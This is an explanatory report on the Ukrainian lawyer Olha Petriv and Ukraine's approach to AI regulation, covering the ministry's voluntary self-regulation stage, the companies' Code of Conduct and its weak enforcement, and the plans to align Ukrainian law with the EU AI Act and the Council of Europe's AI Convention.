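# Olha Petriv on Ukraine's AI regulation and alignment with the EU AI Act

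## Who Olha Petriv is and how Ukraine planned to regulate AI

Olha Petriv is a Ukrainian lawyer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a civil society organisation in Kyiv. She advises Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ("the ministry"), which leads the country's AI policy, and coordinates a voluntary code of conduct for Ukrainian technology companies. Ukraine is a candidate to join the European Union (EU) and will have to apply the EU AI Act once it joins. Much of the Ukrainian debate about AI rules concerns what the country should do before then.

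Petriv gives her fullest answer in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use*, an August 2025 paper she wrote with Olena Spesyvtseva, a copyright and media lawyer at CEDEM. They recommend that Ukraine combine voluntary standards, targeted legislation and coordination between agencies, a mix they expect to leave room for innovation without leaving gaps in critical sectors. They propose a Ukrainian version of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a voluntary standard. The targeted legislation would include an amendment to the Electoral Code requiring political campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A council under the Cabinet of Ministers would handle coordination, and its members would include the ministry, the interior ministry, the security and intelligence services and the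 National Academy of Sciences.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva define their formula loosely. They also call for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" and for harmonisation with the EU AI Act, which is a general law rather than a targeted one. They base their combined approach on a comparison of the EU's broad law with the United States, where Congress and the states legislate on single problems such as deepfakes, and they advise Ukraine to find a "golden mean". They name parts of the EU law that Ukraine should follow, including its risk levels, its transparency rules and the responsibility of providers and developers, but give no order or timetable for enacting them.

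### Petriv's roles

CEDEM, which has specialised in media law since 2006, later began working on AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, its staff now study deepfakes, information manipulation and personal data protection, and train journalists to use AI tools. Petriv belongs to its independent media team. CEDEM's staff profile, *Olha Petriv*, describes her as a member of the ministry's AI committee and CEDEM's representative at the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence. She also belongs to the legal and ethics group for Ukraine's national large language model, a text-generating system that the ministry is building with the telecoms company Kyivstar. CEDEM credits her with contributing to several pieces of national guidance. She founded the AI startup Mahaon.

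The profile gives no dates, and neither does the membership list on the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI Committee* page, where she appears as Olga Petriv among academics, company staff and other lawyers. Her work with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began before it adopted its AI Convention in 2024. The Council's *Ukrainian AI Legal Expert Warns of Growing Disinformation Threat* records that she submitted proposals on the draft covering transparency, accountability and oversight. Neither organisation reports whether the negotiators used her wording. The same account describes her as a member of the ministry's committee by June 2025, when she spoke at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway.

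Petriv probably joined the language model group more recently. *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI*, published by the technology news site dev.ua in the second half of 2025, reported that the lawyer Olena Andriienko would lead the legal and ethics work and that the ministry would form the wider teams afterwards. If the ministry kept to that order, Petriv joined no earlier than the second half of 2025.

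### The EU law that Ukraine expects to apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as techniques that manipulate people without their awareness. High-risk systems, for example those that score students or help to run critical infrastructure, must meet requirements on matters such as data, cybersecurity and human oversight before they go on sale. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a synthetic image. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. Most of the obligations fall on the provider, meaning the company or person that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. Petriv and Spesyvtseva point out that this holds even if the provider did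 not design the system. Organisations that use high-risk systems in their work have fewer duties. The Act also bans police and similar bodies from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with listed exceptions. The two lawyers wrongly describe this as a broader ban on processing personal data for biometric identification, with an exception for law enforcement.

The Act is a regulation, so it is law in every member state without the national legislation that a directive requires. It would bind Ukrainian companies and authorities from the day of accession unless the accession treaty set other terms, though Ukraine would still need a supervisory body able to enforce it. The Act already covers some Ukrainian companies because it applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. The Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, notes this extraterritorial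 effect.

### From the 2020 Concept to the Roadmap

Ukraine's AI policy began with an advisory document, the Concept of Artificial Intelligence Development, which the Cabinet of Ministers approved in December 2020. Petriv and Spesyvtseva summarise it in their paper. It listed problems including low digital literacy, missing or inadequate legal rules, low investment and the lack of common ethical criteria across industries. Under its principles, developers and users should respect the rule of law and personal data legislation, disclose information about their systems and manage risks for as long as a system is in use. Organisations that develop or use AI should also be accountable for how it works.

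On 6 October 2023, the ministry presented a Roadmap for reaching binding law, published in Ukrainian as *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*. Under what the ministry called a bottom-up approach, companies would first get guidance and voluntary rules, and a law would come later. The Roadmap says that "sooner or later" Ukraine would have to implement the EU AI Act as a condition of integration. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister at the time, made the case to foreign readers in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, promising that the first phase would bring no mandatory requirements or penalties.

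### The two stages of the White Paper

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine detailed its plan in June 2024 in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024). The paper was a consultation document with no legal force. It was open for comment for three months, and the ministry intended to revise it into a final version. The plan gave equal weight to the goals of competitive business, human rights and European integration, and it did not cover defence.

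The ministry expected the first stage to last two to three years. The key tool was a set of questions for rating a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Ukraine would adapt the questions from foreign models, including the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which the Roadmap names. Products rated medium or high would have priority for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company tests its system against all future requirements. Officials would also learn there how to judge AI products, a skill that a future regulator would need. Since the state could handle only a few products this way, the ministry planned a legal advisory platform for the others. Companies would receive recommendations based on their product's rating and carry them out with their own staff or with law firms that offered some services free.

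Labelling was to be simpler. A developer would fill in a web form about its training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions its system could make, and get a label for its website. The ministry compared this to food labelling. The developer would choose how much to disclose, and the label would not certify anything.

The ministry also turned to written guidance and voluntary codes of conduct, because none of these tools covered how companies should behave in the meantime. Some of the guidance was general, and some was for single sectors such as journalism or health care. A company that broke a code could damage its reputation but would not be fined. The ministry thought someone should monitor compliance and was still asking readers how, with options including voluntary reports and quarterly meetings.

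The White Paper borrowed the "trusted flagger" from the EU's Digital Services Act to handle complaints about the largest AI platforms. A civil society organisation would screen users' complaints about human rights violations and pass the well-founded ones to the platform, which would give them priority. CEDEM and another group, Digital Security Lab, had already agreed in principle to take the role. The ministry estimated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google could cover about 84 per cent of possible violations. That figure is the four companies' combined share of the global market for generative AI models and platforms in 2023. The estimate holds only if violations occur in proportion to market share, and the ministry gives no evidence that they do.

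In the second stage, Ukraine would pass a law modelled on the EU AI Act and set up a regulator. Drafting was to start as soon as the EU had adopted its own text. The ministry had little freedom over the content. At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova not to wait until accession to regulate AI, and said that a working supervisory body had to exist by then. They set no dates for individual provisions, so the ministry could phase in the demanding ones.

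The ministry also had a commercial argument for copying the EU. It cited a survey in which 125 of 219 AI companies had their headquarters abroad, and took this as a sign that the industry works mainly for foreign markets, though headquarters are a rough guide to where a company's customers are. But companies that sell in the EU must follow the Act anyway, a point the ministry does not discuss, so a Ukrainian copy would mostly affect companies that sell only at home and the people who use their products.

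### Why the ministry put off a binding law

The ministry gave two main reasons for waiting and treated them as equally important. One was the difficulty of enforcing an AI law in wartime. The ministry argues in the White Paper that harm from AI can recur faster than courts can act, as happens with illegal images that stay online while a case proceeds. An AI law therefore needs a regulator that can order a practice to stop at once. Such a body needs money, trained staff and a founding law, and the ministry thought it extremely unlikely that Ukraine could find the resources during the war. If parliament passed an AI law anyway, the state could not find all the offenders, let alone fine them.

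The other reason was inexperience. Lawmakers could base rules for online trade or personal data on older rules for shops and paper files, but AI in its present form has no offline predecessor. The ministry preferred to let other countries go first and "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own".

The enforcement argument is the stronger of the two, and it explains why Ukraine could not apply the whole EU Act in 2024. It is less convincing as a reason to have no new binding rules at all. To give a sense of scale, the ministry cites the £10 million that the British government intended to spend on AI regulation, but that money was for existing regulators. Ukraine could in principle have given an existing body a few narrow duties to enforce, which is close to what Petriv and Spesyvtseva mean by targeted legislation. The ministry wrote that it had no better tool than guidance for the time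 being, and it reminded companies that existing law still applied, including the right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. Public opinion was not an obstacle to a law either. In a Kantar survey that the White Paper quotes, 45 per cent of Ukrainians thought one was needed, 14 per cent were against and 41 per cent had not decided.

Those two to three years have now largely passed, but the approach is still in place. On its *Regulation* page, the ministry schedules both the voluntary codes and the drafting of the Ukrainian law through 2026. In March 2026, *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), still described the bottom-up approach as current policy. It added that the EU was itself reconsidering parts of the Act, a newer reason for caution.

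### What Petriv helped draft and what the ministry decided

Petriv's contribution is clearest in the ministry's June 2025 guidance for AI developers, *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025). The ministry names her there as one of 15 contributors and CEDEM as one of its partner organisations. The guidance covers training data, model choice, human rights, copyright, privacy and competition law, and is not legally binding.

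The evidence for her other drafting work is CEDEM's own profile, where CEDEM credits her with contributions to the guidelines on intellectual property and the recommendations on AI in the media. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the media recommendations to 24 January 2024. The profile also lists an "AI Development Roadmap", presumably the Roadmap of 2023. When the ministry presented that document in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), it thanked the experts on its committee as a group without naming them, so no particular passage can safely be attributed to her. CEDEM does not list the White Paper, and the ministry credits its development to Gordiy Rumyantsev, another lawyer on the committee.

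The committee only advises. The ministry chose the two stages, the length of the wait and the EU model, and Petriv has since departed from its approach on one point. Both the Roadmap and the White Paper warn against mixing EU rules with provisions from other countries' laws, because this would make the EU Act harder to implement later. Petriv and Spesyvtseva want Ukraine to borrow from the United States as well. A voluntary version of the NIST framework would not go against the ministry's warning, which concerns legislation. But they also suggest that the state could require the framework when buying AI systems. A supplier would then have to satisfy both the American framework and the European rules that the ministry wants companies to prepare for.

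## Voluntary rules for companies: the case and the objections

On 30 June 2025, 14 technology companies signed a memorandum that set up Ukraine's first self-regulatory organisation for AI. They agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct, which nearly all of them had signed six months earlier, and to report on it every year. In *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025), an announcement by the IT Ukraine Association, the industry's trade body, Petriv called the arrangement a bold step by Ukrainian business towards the truly ethical use of AI. She said that Ukraine had again shown itself to be a pioneer, and she sees the organisation as proof that Ukrainian companies can set the tone for responsible technology worldwide.

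This argument is about leadership, and Petriv does not explain in the statement how the organisation would make products safer. "Pioneer" is accurate only within Ukraine, because in the same announcement the association lists the G7, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and several American companies as already developing or using codes, standards and audits. In their 2025 paper, Petriv and Spesyvtseva give a more practical reason, that voluntary standards leave room for innovation.

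### Why the ministry and the companies wanted a code

Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, told the IT Ukraine Association that companies adopting high standards early would gain the trust of investors, partners and clients. The ministry planned to spread the best of their practices across the wider market later. The association also argued that government regulation often lags behind the technology and that companies can act sooner.

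The ministry had promised more when companies signed the Code in December 2024, saying in a statement quoted in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian IT leaders set standards for the use of AI* (2024) that the signatories had confirmed their products would respect human rights. dev.ua's *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies* went further, stating that readers could use these products "without risks", which no code of conduct can guarantee.

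Several companies gave their reasons for joining in *Ethical implementation of AI*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, head of AI at the software company MacPaw, wanted to help define the rules instead of only adapting to them, and to prepare for European regulation. Andriy Kusyy, whose company LetsData detects disinformation campaigns, expected shared rules to raise trust in Ukrainian AI on the global market. Valtech's managers warned that people would abandon AI if they did not believe companies were using it honestly. Denys Sudilkovsky of the property platform LUN saw joining as a way to acknowledge the company's responsibility.

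Oleksii Skrypka, founder of the voice technology company EVE.calls, called membership an investment in trust. He also argued for it on the grounds that technology often outpaces the law, so a system can do real damage without formally breaking any law. One of his examples was credit scoring that relies on indirect signs, such as the type of device a person uses, and rejects applicants without a clear explanation.

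None of these companies presented the Code as a substitute for legislation. Oleksandr Chumak, chief technical officer of the ride-hailing service Uklon, also wanted state regulation and laws adapted to European rules. Mariana Tataryn, a board adviser at the research centre WINSTARS.AI, wanted independent audits and clear rules from the state. Both positions fit the ministry's bottom-up approach.

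### From the declaration to the Memorandum

The process began with the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, a statement of intent dated 24 September 2024 with nine signature blocks. The companies listed eight principles, promised to send someone to a drafting group and aimed to finish a code within three months. The text does not name the companies, but the people who signed mostly match later signatories of the Code: Grammarly, MacPaw, DroneUA, WINSTARS.AI, Gametree.me, YouScan.io, EVE.calls and Valtech. The ninth company was probably LetsData, because the remaining block has the job title of LetsData's chief executive, although it repeats the name of the WINSTARS.AI signatory, apparently by mistake.

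The companies met their deadline. The *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2024) is dated 16 December 2024 and lists 14 signatories. The newcomers were LUN, SoftServe, Uklon, the tutoring platform Preply and BlueBird, which makes military electronics. BlueBird was an odd addition because the Code does not cover national security or defence.

BlueBird signed the Code but not the later Memorandum (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025). The software company Yieldy joined the Memorandum instead, so each document began with 14 companies, 13 of which signed both. dev.ua's *14 leading Ukrainian IT companies signed a memorandum* lists only 13 members, omitting Preply, although Preply's head of finance is among the signatories.

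A later copy of the Code on the server of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has 17 signatories, with Artellence, Vodafone Ukraine and Berta added. The copy keeps the original date, so it is unclear when these three signed. Signing the Code does not make a company a member of the self-regulatory organisation, and there is no evidence that the three are members. Yieldy is on neither list, though as a member it has agreed to follow the Code.

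### What the companies promised

The Code has eight principles:

- a risk-based approach
- safety and robustness
- privacy and data protection
- equity and fairness
- transparency
- human oversight and monitoring
- awareness building and leadership
- intellectual property

Each consists of a general commitment and a list of actions that a company might take to meet it.

Under the fairness principle, companies must design systems that avoid discrimination and must train them on representative data. Suggested actions include auditing datasets for bias and appointing someone to assess the system's effect on human rights. Another is to avoid social scoring, manipulating people's behaviour and real-time facial recognition, unless the law explicitly permits it. The EU AI Act bans or restricts similar practices, but under the Code, avoiding them is only one possible way to comply.

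The transparency principle commits companies to explaining what their systems can and cannot do and to disclosing the sources of their training data. A company might tell users that they are talking to a machine, or warn them that the machine's answers may contain errors. The suggested action on training data is weaker than the commitment, because companies need only describe the types of data in general terms.

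Human oversight is the most demanding of the principles for companies whose systems make decisions about people. A person must be able to review and correct the system's decisions, and users must be able to challenge any decision that has legal or other significant consequences. For example, a recruitment site that screens applicants automatically would need to let rejected applicants ask for a human review.

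The companies apply the principles only within the limits of their internal policies, confidentiality agreements and other contracts, and they often choose the measures themselves. During the initial implementation phase, for which the Code sets no end date, a company complies if it carries out at least one example from the principles in a reporting period and describes it in its report. A company could therefore comply by labelling its chatbot and reporting that it had done so, even if it did nothing about bias or privacy.

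### How enforcement works

A company that wants to sign the Code must meet at least one of four criteria in the Memorandum. It can show documentation of its own AI system, a team of AI specialists, real uses of its AI, or public activity in the field, such as taking part in conferences. These criteria don't establish that a company works with AI responsibly. Applicants must also agree to follow the Code, explain how they plan to apply it and say whether they have an internal policy on ethical AI. The Memorandum is inconsistent about who admits applicants. Under clause 5.2 the members vote, but under clause 7.4 the secretariat decides. To join the organisation itself, a company also needs a recommendation from an existing member and a vote of the members.

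Representatives of CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association make up the secretariat. CEDEM also initiated the Code, together with the ministry and its AI committee, and Petriv was the contact for companies that wanted to sign. By 31 January, every signatory must send the secretariat a report on the previous year. The secretariat assesses the report and can recommend improvements. The Memorandum allows audits but does not require them.

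The report form, published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, is mostly a list of documents. For each principle, the company states whether it applies, names the internal documents that govern it and gives the date of their last review. The company then describes its plans for the coming year and can add confirmation from an independent third party. Five of the principles should normally apply to every company, and the organisation can check further if a company marks one of them as not applicable.

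The form is a weak test of how a company's AI behaves. A company could have an up-to-date fairness policy and a biased product, and only the policy would appear on the form. The Code requires companies to report any problems they had in complying, and the Memorandum requires them to report violations they found, but the form has no field for either. A closing note limits the report to principles the company implemented or worked on during the year, so companies can leave out the ones they neglected.

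Outsiders may never see the companies' reports. The IT Ukraine Association wrote that companies must report publicly, but under the Code they share the reports with fellow signatories. The Code says they must publish only some material about their work each year, such as blog posts, and the Memorandum does not require them to publish the reports either.

Clause 8.3.1 of the Memorandum sets out the possible consequences of a violation. The secretariat can issue a warning with a deadline, or demand corrective action and extra reporting. A company can also temporarily lose some of its membership rights. It can be excluded only for systematic violations or a refusal to comply. The secretariat asks for exclusion when a company misses the deadline, ignores a demand or breaks the Code at least twice. Any member can also propose excluding another.

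A general meeting needs more than half of the members to take part, or eight of the original 14, and five of those eight can vote to exclude a company. An excluded member can appeal within 15 days, but needs the support of at least 51 per cent of all members, or eight companies. The main obstacle to exclusion may be social, because everyone who votes for it has to sign the minutes. There are no fines, and a member can leave the organisation with six months' notice.

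### Krakovetsky's objections

Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who heads the company DevRain and has written a book on generative AI, told Mezha that the initiative deserved support. But he argued that the companies had only signed a memorandum, without formally creating an organisation, and that such a document has no legal force and is mainly declarative. He is right about legal force. The Memorandum provides for a general meeting and a secretariat but not for registering a legal entity, and the heaviest penalty is exclusion. The OECD also classes the Code as non-binding in its policy database entry *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025). "Declarative" is a little harsh for an agreement with a reporting deadline and an exclusion procedure, but the description will be fair if nobody uses them.

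Krakovetsky also objected that ethics, unlike law, has no clear and universal criteria. For example, is it unethical for a company to use a service from OpenAI or Midjourney while copyright holders are suing the provider, or to automate the design of advertising banners if designers lose their jobs? The Code does not settle either case. Its intellectual property principle requires companies to obey the law and avoid infringement, but gives no guidance on using a supplier whose legal position is in dispute. None of the eight principles deals with job losses. The suggested actions make the principles more concrete, but a company can follow several of them without learning whether a particular use of AI is acceptable.

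The Code also overlaps with existing law. As Krakovetsky pointed out, Ukraine's personal data law and the EU's data protection rules already cover privacy. The Code's principles on privacy and intellectual property are largely promises to obey existing laws. Other parts go beyond existing law, at least for companies that operate only in Ukraine, which has no AI law of its own. Examples include labelling chatbots and letting users challenge decisions with significant but non-legal consequences.

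Krakovetsky's last objection was that following every principle would make a project excessively long and expensive, and that Ukrainian companies could hardly manage what OpenAI and Meta, with far more money, have not. The documents address this objection better than the others, because companies can match their measures to the risk and, for now, comply by reporting a single example. But these low requirements, which are largely why a small company can afford to follow the Code, also make the problem of weak enforcement worse. If the organisation raised the minimum to cover all eight principles, the cost objection would be much stronger.

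Krakovetsky proposed certification instead. Companies would assess low-risk products themselves, while independent experts would check systems that affect people's lives and safety. Industry benchmarks could test for bias or manipulation. This would deal with the main defect of the report form, which records policies instead of testing products. Third-party confirmation is a small step in that direction, but it is optional for companies and covers only the information in the report. Krakovetsky did not criticise CEDEM's double role as initiator of the Code and part of the secretariat.

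### Weak incentives and missing results

Petriv had acknowledged a weakness in self-regulation only days before the companies signed the Memorandum. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, she spoke about the gap between fast-moving AI tools and the public's ability to recognise manipulation. The Council of Europe paraphrases her as highlighting, among other problems, weak incentives for voluntary self-regulation and a lack of oversight over foreign platforms. In remarks the Council quotes directly, she called Ukraine's self-regulation initiative a crucial step against disinformation, but not enough without teaching children to think critically.

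The Council does not record which incentives she wanted to strengthen, but the companies' own reasons for signing suggest where incentives are weak. A business that sells in the EU or is looking for foreign investors has more to gain from signing than one that sells only in Ukraine. People who spread disinformation have no reason to sign. Krakovetsky similarly told Mezha that well-known companies avoid violations because they fear for their reputation, but that this does not stop attackers. No large foreign social media platform has signed either, so the Code does little about the platforms that worried Petriv.

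The first annual reports were due on 31 January 2026. No company's report appears to be public, and there is no sign that the organisation has excluded anyone. CEDEM's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, lists the creation of the organisation as an achievement and repeats the reporting duty, but does not say how many companies reported. This lack of information is weak evidence of failure, because CEDEM's report covers the year before the deadline and companies may have shared their reports privately. But without more information, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the Code has changed how any product works. The only visible growth is three more signatories to the Code.

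The OECD's entry, updated in December 2025, lists the Code as active and describes it as an interim measure while Ukraine prepares binding legislation. Work on that legislation had begun by June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026).

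## Bringing Ukrainian law into line with European rules

In August 2025, Petriv and Spesyvtseva advised Ukraine to start adopting EU rules on AI before it had to, which they called "voluntary and initiative approximation to EU law". Their main reason was that the EU AI Act will apply in Ukraine as soon as the country joins the EU. They also saw an urgent need for clear standards, since Ukrainians were already using AI without a law written for it.

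They want Ukrainian law to adopt the Act's risk levels and its transparency and safety rules. They also want it to specify who is responsible for decisions that AI systems make or carry out, with separate obligations for developers, providers, users and the state. The Act gives companies duties and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't give people harmed by AI systems a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Ukraine would have to look outside the Act for a rule on who pays when, for instance, a system wrongly refuses someone a loan.

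The two lawyers seem to have relied partly on an outdated version of the Act. They give it 12 chapters and place sandboxes in the fifth, as in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final text has 13 chapters and covers sandboxes in the sixth. This error is harmless. They also write that the Act introduces mandatory certification for systems used in biometric identification, critical infrastructure and educational or professional assessment, which could mislead companies. Most providers of these systems check their own products and sign a declaration that they meet the requirements. Of these systems, only some biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

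### Personal data and copyright

Petriv and Spesyvtseva want Ukraine to amend its personal data protection law to cover how AI systems collect, store, use and transfer data. The amended law would also set requirements for automated processing, ban biometric identification without special permission and add safeguards for AI in public administration.

There is a good argument for doing this early. The EU AI Act builds on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Ukraine has only partly implemented, as parliament's Research Service points out in a study of how to adopt the two together. For example, the GDPR protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A Ukrainian bill from October 2022 would introduce the GDPR's main principles, but parliament has adopted it only as a basis for further work. If an AI law came first, companies would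 have to meet European standards for their training data while an older Ukrainian law governed whether they could hold that data.

The Research Service also cites the scholars Dniprov and Nikitin, who think Ukraine could strengthen protection against biometric systems without copying the EU's categories. It could require a clear legal basis for each use, a proportionality test, independent supervision and limits on how long anyone keeps the data. This is close to the targeted legislation that Petriv and Spesyvtseva favour, and parliament could pass it without waiting for a general AI law. Ukraine's human rights ombudsman already supervises data protection, so the state would not need to build a regulator from scratch.

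Their advice on copyright is less developed. They say that anyone who trains a model on protected works needs the rights holders' permission unless an exception applies, but they do not say which exceptions Ukraine should have. EU law lets developers copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs. Ukraine may settle the question separately from the AI law. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, a mechanism for using protected works in AI training is scheduled for December 2027.

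### A recruitment tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a Kyiv company sells employers software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. If it sells only in Ukraine, it has no legal duties specific to AI. If it signed the Code, it would promise that applicants can challenge a rejection and have a person review it, but for now it could comply by carrying out and reporting a single measure. Kozhukhar and Petrenko note that personal data and intellectual property rules still bind companies during the voluntary stage, so the company needs lawful grounds for processing the CVs whether or not it signs.

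When the company sells to an employer in the EU, it must comply with the AI Act, which classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts tools that perform only minor tasks, but not if they profile applicants. The company must manage risks for as long as the product is in use, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. Before the sale, it must assess the product, sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. Because it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with the lower of the two as the limit for a small company.

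After a change to the Act in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027. They will cover a version already on the market by then only if the company significantly changes its design. Other rules already apply. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so the company cannot offer EU employers a tool that reads applicants' faces for signs of nervousness. If its product includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, the chatbot must make clear that it is a machine.

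A Ukrainian law modelled on the Act would impose similar duties on sales in Ukraine. If the requirements matched, the exporter would have little new to do, although it might have to file its paperwork twice because the EU would not accept a Ukrainian declaration before accession. The change would be much bigger for a company that sells only in Ukraine, which would go from a promise it can break without penalty to documentation, assessment and possible fines. Job applicants in Ukraine would probably gain the most. If parliament copied the Act's remedies, they could complain to a regulator and ask the employer to explain how the software contributed to a rejection.

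Member states may not duplicate an EU regulation in national law, so most of the Ukrainian law would lapse on accession, when the Act would apply directly. The benefit of copying the Act's duties on companies therefore depends on how many years the Ukrainian law is in force before accession. But Ukraine will need a regulator whenever it joins.

### Sandboxes, a coordination council and the American framework

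Petriv and Spesyvtseva say Ukraine already takes part in implementing the Act through regulatory sandboxes. The ministry and the Ukrainian Startup Fund run one for AI and blockchain products. It received 90 applications in a year, and 15 products passed an audit involving 23 experts, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*.

A Ukrainian sandbox cannot yet offer companies the legal benefits of an EU one. In the EU, a company can use the authority's final report as evidence that it complies with the Act. Authorities also cannot fine it for breaching the Act during testing if it followed their guidance in good faith. Ukraine has no AI fines to waive, and EU regulators do not have to accept its reports. The recruitment company would still get expert advice and a chance to find problems before its first sale abroad.

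The two lawyers want Ukrainian legislation to set requirements for data protection, ethical checks and the supervision of testing in sandboxes. Their model is the EU's conditions for using personal data in sandboxes. The data must stay in a separate environment that only authorised people can enter, nobody may transfer it outside, and the company must delete it at the end. The authority also publishes a short summary of the project. These conditions apply to projects that serve a substantial public interest, in areas such as health or energy, so a commercial recruitment tool would probably not qualify. By June 2028, the Ministry of Digital Transformation plans to make the sandbox permanent through a regulatory act and to have tested at least 200 projects, a steep increase on 15 audits in a year.

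Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommend an independent AI ethics body to monitor respect for human rights, and give their proposed coordination council under the Cabinet of Ministers as an example. The council could issue guidance to public bodies, but it would not be independent, since its members would include ministries and security services that use AI themselves. It also could not serve as the supervisory authority required by the EU AI Act, which must be independent and impartial. Ukraine would need both a council and a supervisory authority, or one regulator that also handled coordination.

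Their plan for the NIST risk framework is more concrete. Ukraine would translate it, adapt it as a voluntary state standard and recommend it to public bodies, starting with those responsible for national security. They also point to NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI, which describes 12 risks and more than 200 actions for managing them. A company that followed the framework would do some of the risk management work the EU Act requires, but this would not prove compliance, because the standards the Act recognises for that purpose are those developed for it in Europe.

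The two lawyers describe American policy as a pendulum, but part of that description rests on a wrong date. They write that the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set strict requirements for AI, two months after President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025. The Biden administration actually issued the memorandum in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The error does not affect the case for using the NIST framework, which is voluntary.

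### The AI Convention and HUDERIA

Petriv and Spesyvtseva also argue that Ukraine must develop AI legislation because it "joined" the Council of Europe's AI Convention in 2025. Ukraine signed the treaty in May 2025, but a signature only commits a state not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The treaty's obligations would bind Ukraine only after parliament ratified it and it took effect. To take effect, it needs ratification by at least five signatories, including three Council of Europe members. In June 2026, the ministry still described Ukraine as a signatory, and there is no sign that parliament has ratified it since.

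The Convention's final text covers transparency, accountability and oversight, which were also the subjects of Petriv's proposals. These were common demands, so the overlap does not show that she influenced the text. The Convention also requires states to protect equality and privacy, to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to give people a way to challenge harmful uses. Each state must have an effective oversight mechanism and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

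The Convention's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. If a Ukrainian ministry hired the recruitment company to screen civil service candidates, the full obligations would cover that work, but Ukraine could regulate the company's sales to private employers more lightly.

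This flexibility weakens the Convention as an argument for a law like the EU AI Act. The legal analysis site CodeUA (2025) explains that Ukraine could implement the treaty through a dedicated law or through other regulatory and voluntary measures. But CodeUA wrongly presents the articles on risk management and reporting as direct duties of businesses. Both articles apply to states, and governments submit the reports to the treaty's conference of parties.

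HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, is a voluntary way to do the risk work that the Convention demands. It has four parts, which the recruitment company could use as follows:

- **Risk analysis.** The company describes what the tool does, where employers use it and whom it affects, and decides how thorough the rest of the assessment must be.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** It consults people whom the tool could harm, such as disabled applicants or those with gaps in their employment.
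- **Impact assessment.** It estimates how serious and likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or reduce the harms and how applicants can seek a remedy.

The company then repeats the assessment as the tool or its use changes. Petriv and Spesyvtseva's summary leaves out the consultation, the part a company is least able to do alone. The ministry's plans may have the same gap. The ministry has held HUDERIA workshops, and its draft plan for 2026–2028 includes a voluntary online assessment by December 2027 that would identify ethical risks automatically. Developers would still have to consult applicants themselves, though an online form could remind them to do so.

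### How the timetable changed in 2026

Petriv and Spesyvtseva's paper described alignment with EU law as "currently not mandatory", but seven months later it had become a condition of membership. SUD.UA reports that in March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its accession conditions for all groups of negotiating chapters, including one on harmonising AI law. In April, Ukraine approved a national programme for adapting its legislation to EU law, which provides for a separate law on AI. A working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials and outside experts, first met in June and discussed the bill's structure and preparations for a regulator.

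The ministry said that Ukraine was completing the stage of self-regulation and was ready for "clear legislative rules". SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports the ministry's evidence, which was mostly counts of documents published, companies signed up and products audited. These figures show that the ministry carried out much of its plan, but not that companies were ready for binding duties.

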